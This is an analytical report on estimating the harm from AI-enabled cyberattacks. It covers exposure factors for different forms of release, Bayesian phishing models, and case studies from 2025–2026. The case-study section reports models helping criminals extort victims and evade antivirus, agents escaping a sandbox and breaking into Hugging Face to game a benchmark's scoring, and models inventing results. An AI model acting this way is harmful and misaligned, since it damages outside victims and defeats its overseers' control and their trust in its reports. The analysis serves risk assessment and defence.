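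The estimate starts with the worldwide cost of cybercrime, which *Global cybercrime damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts at $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper reviews 27 earlier estimates and combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and figures for worldwide spending on security. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report a crime, and the FBI's figure doesn't cover the whole world.

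The $500 billion in harm includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defense, such as the instrument maker's antivirus subscription. It excludes damaged reputations and the value of stolen intellectual property, such as the instrument maker's designs.

Anterola and colleagues divide this total among ten types of attack and five tiers of attacker. They then estimate how many extra attempts there would be, and how many of those would succeed, if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public interface.

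| Type of attack | Baseline harm per year | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Tiers 1 and 2:** phishing, common malware, email fraud, ransomware against smaller firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| **Tier 3:** ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| **Tiers 4 and 5:** zero-day attacks on hardened targets, attacks through suppliers, infrastructure and national-scale attacks | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
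| **Total** | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The phishing estimate assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI. The AI model adds 20%, or 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed and cause $10,000 in harm each. The added harm is $19.2 billion a year.

Only the $500 billion total comes from outside research. Anterola and colleagues chose the other figures, which they describe as their own priors, so that the ten rows would add up to it. The large share of harm assigned to small crimes is therefore an assumption. They put the baseline harm from phishing and account takeover at $80 billion a year, whereas Jackson and colleagues write that Americans reported a little over $70 million in phishing and spoofing losses to the FBI for 2024. The two figures cover different places and different crimes, and a theft that began with a phishing message may appear in another FBI category. Still, the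 roughly thousandfold gap shows that the available data are of little use for confirming or correcting the $80 billion figure.

For attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume that 60% of the extra attempts succeed, because the newer version of Mythos Preview completed six out of ten attacks on the AI Security Institute's range. But the range has no defenders and the model starts with initial access, so a large company should be considerably harder to attack. When they multiply the chances of passing each stage, using figures from Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, they get a success rate of 8.4%. They leave the sevenfold difference as an open question. At the lower rate, the harm from this tier would be about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

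The calculation also leaves out one of the three parts of the added harm, because it counts the extra attempts at their higher success rate but assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from the model. In the example with 10,000 attempts, this method would count $150 million and omit the $100 million from the higher success rate on the original attempts. If existing attackers in the first three tiers achieved the same success rates as the new ones, the total would rise by $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion.

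The estimate also ignores what defenders gain from AI, which makes it too high. Anterola and colleagues calculate that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from the first two tiers, and to $18.25 billion if it prevented all of that harm.

The estimate stays far above the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point, whichever corrections one accepts. They consider this their most reliable conclusion because it holds across the whole range for the baseline. However, $1 billion is 0.2% of $500 billion. The model would reach it by increasing phishing attempts by 0.3% instead of 20%, with the other increases reduced in proportion. Almost any model that criminals found useful would exceed such a limit.

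The estimates also differ little between strong and weaker models. By the same method, GPT-5.5 adds an estimated $55.9 billion in harm a year, and a model that never completes the test range adds $49.9 billion. Most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other simple crimes, which the range doesn't test.

### How the form of release changes the estimate

A developer can reduce exposure by restricting who may use a model. To account for this, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor that measures exposure relative to unrestricted public access.

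| Form of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| **Public access** | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| **Public access with safety filters** | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| **Vetted users only** | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| **Internal use only** | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted users varies because a petty criminal will rarely pass an identity check, while a state agency can set up a convincing front company. For each kind of attacker, Anterola and colleagues define the factor as

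s = A × C × T × D + L,

where A is the attackers' access, C is the share of the model's capability that they can still use, T is how much work they can get through, D is their chance of avoiding detection, and L is leakage, for example through stolen weights. As an invented example, let 10% of attackers get access, with 80% of the capability, half of the usual volume of work and a 50% chance of avoiding detection. This gives 0.02. With leakage of 0.005, exposure is 2.5% of what it would be under public access.

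Even that would not be low enough to bring $67.9 billion below $1 billion. A developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of public access (1 ÷ 67.9). This percentage depends on the assumed cost of worldwide cybercrime, and would be about 7% at $100 billion a year and 0.7% at $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues present the 1.5% as a target that auditors could check, but don't claim that any existing access program meets it.

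In Anterola and colleagues' table, access for vetted users does meet it, but only because of another set of guesses. They assume that exposure to the criminals who attack large companies would be 0.9% of the public level. If it were 5%, the total for vetted access would be just over $1 billion. Whether a release is acceptable may thus depend on how many ransomware gangs get past an identity check, which they had no measurements of.

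The $1 billion figure is an awkward reference point because California's law applies it to damage from a single incident, whereas the estimate is an annual total for millions of separate crimes. Many small thefts can therefore add up to more than $1 billion, while the expected harm from a possible disaster may fall below it. If a model added a 1% chance per year of a $20 billion attack on a power grid, its expected harm would be $200 million a year. That is below the threshold, even though the attack would do 20 times the damage named in the law.

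Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say they use the figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. That is reasonable for their claim about public access, where the estimate is far above the threshold. The 1.5% target has no such margin because it is the ratio of the two numbers.

### Bayesian networks and phishing

A harm estimate may be wrong within months, as criminals get new tools and companies improve their filters. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend using Bayesian networks, which make it easier to revise an estimate as evidence arrives. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain factors, called nodes, with arrows showing which factors influence which. Each node has several possible states, whose probabilities depend on the nodes pointing to it. Entering new evidence at one node also changes the probabilities of the connected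 nodes.

Jackson and colleagues' main example is a network for phishing. Its nodes include how well AI writes, how credible the message is, what kind of attacker sends it, and how good the recipient's email filter is. The last node is whether an employee opens the malicious email. They don't calculate a risk with this network, but they collect evidence that could inform it. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on links in phishing messages that an AI system had researched and written on its own. The click rate was about the same for messages by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing messages. The same study found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

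The two click rates are enough for a very small network. If 20% of phishing messages come from such AI systems (an invented figure), the chance that a delivered message gets a click is

0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 12% = 20.4%.

If a survey then shows that AI systems write half of all phishing messages, the chance of a click rises to 33%. The network can also be used to infer a cause from its effect. With the original 20% share, if an employee clicks, the probability that an AI system wrote the message rises from 20% to 53% (10.8 ÷ 20.4).

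Adding a node for the email filter shows why the structure is useful. If the filter stops 60% of messages, 8.2% of all messages sent lead to a click. If AI systems then write half of the messages but the filter improves and stops 80%, the figure falls to 6.6%. A threshold based only on how well a model writes would miss that attackers get fewer clicks even though they have become more persuasive.

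Analysts can also vary one node at a time to find out which most influences the result, and so where better evidence would be worth gathering. Murray and colleagues' risk models are also Bayesian networks, but their experts estimated the chance of passing each stage only in relation to the stage before it. These estimates are enough to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not to reliably infer what success at one stage implies about another.

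Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address. Researchers also have to keep revising the structure of the network as well as its numbers, or it will become obsolete. There is no standard way to turn an AI test result into a probability, so Murray and colleagues used expert judgment for this step.

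Checking a finished network is even harder, because nobody has a record of catastrophic AI attacks to compare it with. Jackson and colleagues propose several partial checks, such as whether the network covers all the important factors and whether it would have predicted later incidents.

The phishing network also ends too early for an outcome threshold, because opening an email does not by itself harm the victim. The network would need further nodes for whether the attacker gets into an account, how far the attacker gets from there, and how much the victim loses. Data is scarcest for these later nodes.

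### Whether an estimate should decide a release

Koessler and colleagues recommend using harm estimates indirectly. Developers would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk models to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions such as whether to release a model mainly on those thresholds.

In the example with 10,000 attempts, a developer might accept at most $100 million in added harm per year. It expects a new model to raise the number of attempts to 12,000. At $1 million per success, total harm would reach the permitted $300 million if 2.5% of the attempts succeeded. The developer then asks experts what test result corresponds to a real success rate of 2.5%. If they say a 30% completion rate on a certain test network, that rate becomes the capability threshold. When the model is ready, the developer runs the test and doesn't have to estimate the harm again.

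One advantage is that experts do the difficult work of estimating harm before anyone knows how the model will score. A company that estimated the harm just before a planned release could easily convince itself to assume slightly fewer attackers or a slightly more effective identity check. Outsiders can also repeat a test more easily than an estimate.

However, any error in the harm estimate carries over to the capability threshold, where it is hidden from view. A limit of 30% may be based on nine people's guesses about criminals, even though it looks like a technical standard. The threshold also becomes outdated if the number of attackers changes, and it doesn't account for how the model is released, although estimated harm differs by a factor of more than 200 between public and vetted access. Once a model has crossed the threshold, a developer would still need the harm model, or something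 like it, to decide which safeguards are sufficient.

Anterola and colleagues say that they follow this approach, but their proposed minimum, a complete attack on the test range, doesn't come from their harm model. In that model, going from no completions to GPT-5.5's two in ten adds $6 billion to an existing total of almost $50 billion. A threshold based on these estimates would concern phishing and fraud, and weaker models would already have crossed it. Either the estimates for simple crimes are far too high, or the test range covers the kind of attack that causes the smaller share of the harm.

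That conflict is a reason to write estimates as numbers. Two managers can agree that a model would not cause "significant financial loss" without noticing that one of them expects 100 extra attacks and the other 10,000. With figures, they would see the disagreement and know what to investigate. Jackson and colleagues add that vague words allow a threshold to shift as AI improves. Murray and colleagues point out that a developer can't say how far a safeguard reduces risk if nobody has estimated the risk.

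The charge of false precision is also justified. Anterola and colleagues calculate the required exposure to three significant digits (0.0147) from a baseline that is uncertain by a factor of ten and from inputs they chose themselves. They warn readers about this, but people tend to repeat a number without its caveats.

Jackson and colleagues see probability ranges as a remedy. Ranges are better than single figures, but they cover only the uncertainty that someone thought to include. A range omits the risk from a missing scenario, such as software that spreads by itself. A narrow range can also mislead. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts agreed more closely than the human experts did, possibly because all five were the same language model.

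A manager who rates a model "moderate" without using numbers has still made a judgment about attackers, success rates and losses, but nobody else can inspect it. The estimates so far are too weak to justify releasing a model on the grounds that its expected harm is $0.9 billion and the limit is $1 billion. They are more useful for comparing options, because some of the errors cancel. If worldwide cybercrime costs $200 billion a year rather than $500 billion, the estimates for public and vetted access fall by the same proportion, and vetted access still looks about 200 times safer. The main remaining uncertainty is the exposure factor, and a developer can gather evidence on that by paying testers to try to get past its identity checks.

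## Comparing the scenarios with real attacks that used AI

Estimates of the harm from AI-enabled attacks depend heavily on expert judgment, so it is useful to check them against real attacks. These attacks can show which stages attackers hand over to a model, what people still do themselves, and how often a break-in leads to serious harm. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 are especially informative because the company that made the model could read records of what the model had done.

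### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Claude Code took part in every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find vulnerable ones, helped with lateral movement during live break-ins, and wrote malware. When security software detected a malicious program, Claude Code supplied an altered version. It also sorted the stolen records, calculated how much to demand based on the victims' finances, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal specified preferred methods in advance and directed the operation throughout.

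The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid. If all 17 organizations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold in California's law. The victims also had to investigate the break-ins, and nobody can make leaked medical records private again, but the known losses are far below $1 billion.

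The closest match among Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios is the one in which a few criminals get in with bought passwords, steal data and demand money. The match is good, but Murray and colleagues finished their list after Anthropic had published the case, so they did not predict it. The real victims also included emergency services, which none of the nine scenarios covers.

The case also shows that a model can help after the break-in. A test on The Last Ones ends when the model controls the network, so it can't measure help with setting a ransom or finding the most damaging documents. Such help could increase the harm per successful attack even if the success rate stayed the same.

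### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a more automated operation. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored them. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If a handful means four or five, the group breached roughly one target in seven.

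The group built software that divided each attack into small tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. They mostly used standard open-source hacking tools.

People chose the targets and approved the main transitions: from reconnaissance to exploitation, from stealing passwords to using them, and from finding data to taking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack.

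Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, but doesn't explain how it counted the work. People accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time in the example above, but they had a much larger share of the control because the attack could not proceed without their approval. "Tactical" also excludes choosing targets and building the software. The estimate therefore describes how people and AI divided the work during an attack, not how much the model added to what the group could already do.

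If staff time were the group's only limit, operators who did 10 to 20% of the work on each attack could run five to ten times as many. The true gain was probably smaller because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Suppose an attack takes 10 hours of human work without AI and 1.5 hours with it, plus 5 hours to check false claims. The operators would save 35% of their time instead of 85%.

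Outsiders have good reasons to be cautious about the report. Anthropic names no victims, publishes no technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own networks, and sees only what attackers do with Claude. It says it notified authorities and affected organizations, so some people may be able to check its account privately, but the public can't confirm the number of intrusions, the amount of automation or the link to China.

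Anthropic also warns that less experienced groups could now carry out similar attacks. The case is weak evidence for that because GTG-1002 was well funded and professionally organized.

The most useful detail for scenario writers may be that the group attacked many targets at once. In Murray and colleagues' closest scenario, a leading state's top unit steals secrets from one large weapons contractor. A test with a single target could show whether Claude can break in, but not whether it can keep track of many attacks at once.

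### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark that Meta used for Muse Spark 1.1. During the tests, AI agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of it.

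METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents carried out the attack to score well on the benchmark. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to generate the correct answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained those answers. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

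The agents found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and took a limited amount of private data. They also created some of their own obstacles. They interfered with one another's work, some declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, but only after the agents had spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace passwords and access keys. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

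Safeguards on other companies' models hampered the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the material looked like an attack, so it used an open-weight model instead. A developer that adds strict safeguards after a model crosses a threshold could slow down people responding to an intrusion, unless it gives them a way around the restrictions.

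### An attack that nobody ordered

Misuse scenarios start with a person who wants to do harm. OpenAI's staff set up the evaluation, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Murray and colleagues' five levels of attacker, from hobbyists to state units, don't include a developer whose own test goes wrong. It also makes little sense to ask how much the model helped the attacker, because there was no attacker apart from the model.

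In their estimates, Anterola and colleagues treat the added harm from a model as almost zero if only its developer can use it. Yet only the developer could use the model behind this intrusion. Their assumption may still be reasonable for criminals, who would have to steal the model first, but it doesn't cover harm that a model causes without instructions.

That kind of harm may even be more likely inside the company. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for public products, because it wanted to see what the models could do. In a later test, ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

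A developer could include accidents in the expected-harm formula by counting its own test runs in N, along with attempts by criminals. METR reports that OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If one agent in 1,000 started an attack without being asked, 20,000 agents would start 20 attacks. Preventing such attacks requires restrictions on testing, and customer identity checks would not help.

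Meta's 2026 framework might cover such an accident, because its critical level also applies to development and its cyber scenarios don't specify an attacker. But its uplift studies would not detect this risk, because they measure only what a model adds to people's abilities.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also reached other outside systems, and that the company missed several warning signs in the weeks before the intrusion. Agents in the UK AISI test also acted against outsiders. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents have escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR documented dozens more incidents of misbehavior across the major AI companies. Some of these incidents may not have affected outsiders.

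The legal consequences are unsettled. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the intrusion, alleging that it had inadequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*.

### Attacks reported in late 2026

Criminals and spies also automated more of their work in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, according to CyberScoop.

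In November, Google reported that attackers had used a system called exploit_agent to find and exploit vulnerabilities without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the attack as the first of its kind, but Google's claim covered only the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* (Kumari) reports that the attackers' server also held scripts that could support later stages of an attack. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

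The system worked from newly released security updates, so it attacked organizations that had not yet installed them. These attacks don't fit Meta's second cyber outcome, which concerns zero-days, because a fix already existed. But speed alone can give an attacker many more targets, an advantage that a scenario with one unpatched firm would not show. Suppose 3,000 firms install an update at an even pace over 30 days. An attacker who needs 20 days to prepare will find 1,000 firms still exposed, while one who needs one day will find 2,900.

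A campaign in August shows how much speed can matter. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, it began four days after the disclosure of two flaws in print-server software and hit hundreds of organizations. The attackers probably used AI to build their tools and list their targets, judging from the evidence they left behind.

The skill needed for such attacks may also be falling. On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source AI attack framework that criminals had used since at least August against government, finance, healthcare and other sectors. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. The FBI's statement supports Anthropic's warning about inexperienced groups better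 than GTG-1002 did, but it is an assessment and does not measure uplift.

Two other warnings involve victims more directly relevant to an outcome threshold. Switzerland confirmed five attacks that used AI agents, four of them successful, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026)). How close these attacks came to Meta's outcomes depends on what the intruders could do next, since being able to read a power company's email doesn't necessarily let them cut off its customers' electricity. In India, the government's computer emergency team warned that AI-assisted attacks had caused unauthorized payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026)). Those attacks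 are closer to Meta's third outcome, large-scale fraud, but that outcome also requires significant losses.

### Heavy automation, limited harm

The table compares four of the attacks with version 2 of Meta's framework.

| Attack | Closest outcome | Fit with Meta's scenario | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortion of 17 organizations** | Cyber 1 and Cyber 3 | Good: AI sped up the break-ins and automated much of the extortion | Stolen personal data; ransom payments not disclosed |
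| **GTG-1002** | Cyber 1 | Good: AI did most of the hands-on work | A handful of intrusions and stolen data; no financial total |
| **Hugging Face** | Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 | Partial: agents exploited zero-days, but nobody was misusing them | Limited private data taken; machines rebuilt |
| **exploit_agent** | Cyber 1 | Partial: AI automated exploitation, but fixes already existed | None reported |

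None of these attacks clearly caused large-scale casualties or a loss that most people would call catastrophic. The harm also didn't increase with automation. People closely directed the extortion campaign, which did the most obvious damage to the public, while the Hugging Face agents acted without human direction and apparently did less damage, so a developer can't measure danger by the percentage of work done by AI.

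The harm stayed limited for different reasons. Claude's errors hindered GTG-1002, and better models may remove that obstacle. The damage from espionage is also hard to observe, because a government may suffer for years from the loss of a secret without being able to estimate the financial cost. Meta's current outcomes are defined by casualties and financial losses, so even a devastating theft of state secrets might not qualify.

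In the Hugging Face case, the agents' goal probably limited the damage more than any lack of ability did. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers but were looking for information about a test. A hostile government with the same access might have tried to tamper with models that many other companies download. That attempt could have failed, but these agents' harmless goal is no reason to expect the next attackers to do as little damage.

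Even a long record without a catastrophe would prove less than it seems to. If n attacks pass without one, the chance of catastrophe per attack could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence, assuming that the attacks are independent and equally dangerous. For three attacks this is 63%, and for 50 it is about 6%. Showing that the chance is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attacks without a catastrophe. Attacks by older models would not count toward that total if newer ones were more dangerous.

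### What incident reports leave out

Investigators can study only the attacks they find, and careless attackers are easier to find. Google discovered exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed, and Google says current AI attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed. If AI attackers carried out 100 noisy attacks and 100 quiet ones, and defenders detected 80% of the noisy attacks but only 10% of the quiet ones, the defenders' records would contain 80 noisy attacks and 10 quiet ones. AI attackers would then look much clumsier than they are.

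Records of AI accounts have a similar bias, as do the 12,000 attempts that Google DeepMind used to choose its scenarios. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the best way to tell high-risk users from low-risk ones was by how they coordinated AI, not by how skilled they were. But the sample contains only people whom Anthropic's safeguards and investigators caught, so it leaves out anyone who used an open-weight model or whose requests looked like ordinary programming.

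Success rates also depend on who keeps the records. Four of the five Swiss attacks succeeded, compared with perhaps one in seven for GTG-1002. Anthropic could see failed attempts in its users' accounts, while a national authority may never hear about an attack that a company blocked automatically, so these rates don't show that the Swiss attackers were better.

Even telling misuse from an accident can be difficult. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible and suggested someone might have removed a commercial model's restrictions or used an open-weight model. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days later. Without OpenAI's internal records, researchers might have counted the case as a crime by an unknown hacker.

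The companies that publish these reports also have something to gain. Anthropic's accounts advertise both the power of its model and its ability to catch abuse, and Google introduced a security product in response to the threats in its own report. OpenAI has an interest in how the public sees the Hugging Face intrusion, but its admission that staff had noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May is credible because it makes the company look worse.

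METR's investigation was more independent but narrow. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says it disclosed any other important removals in the report. There were so many transcripts that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. They did not assess how much of Hugging Face's network the attacking agents had compromised, so the public has to rely on the companies and the specialists the companies hired for that.

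Safeguards also make the harm from an incident harder to interpret. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them over ten days, and without those bans the campaign might have reached more victims. Meta's framework rates a model's cyber risk before safeguards are applied, so the harm from a campaign that a developer interrupted may understate that risk. The Hugging Face evaluation ran with reduced safeguards, so it is better evidence of what the models could do than of what ordinary users could get them to do.

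METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations. The logs should include failed attempts, the time people spent on each attack, and the victims' losses, so that attacks can be compared with scenarios. For GTG-1002, its operators' hours per successful intrusion would be better evidence of the model's contribution than an estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.
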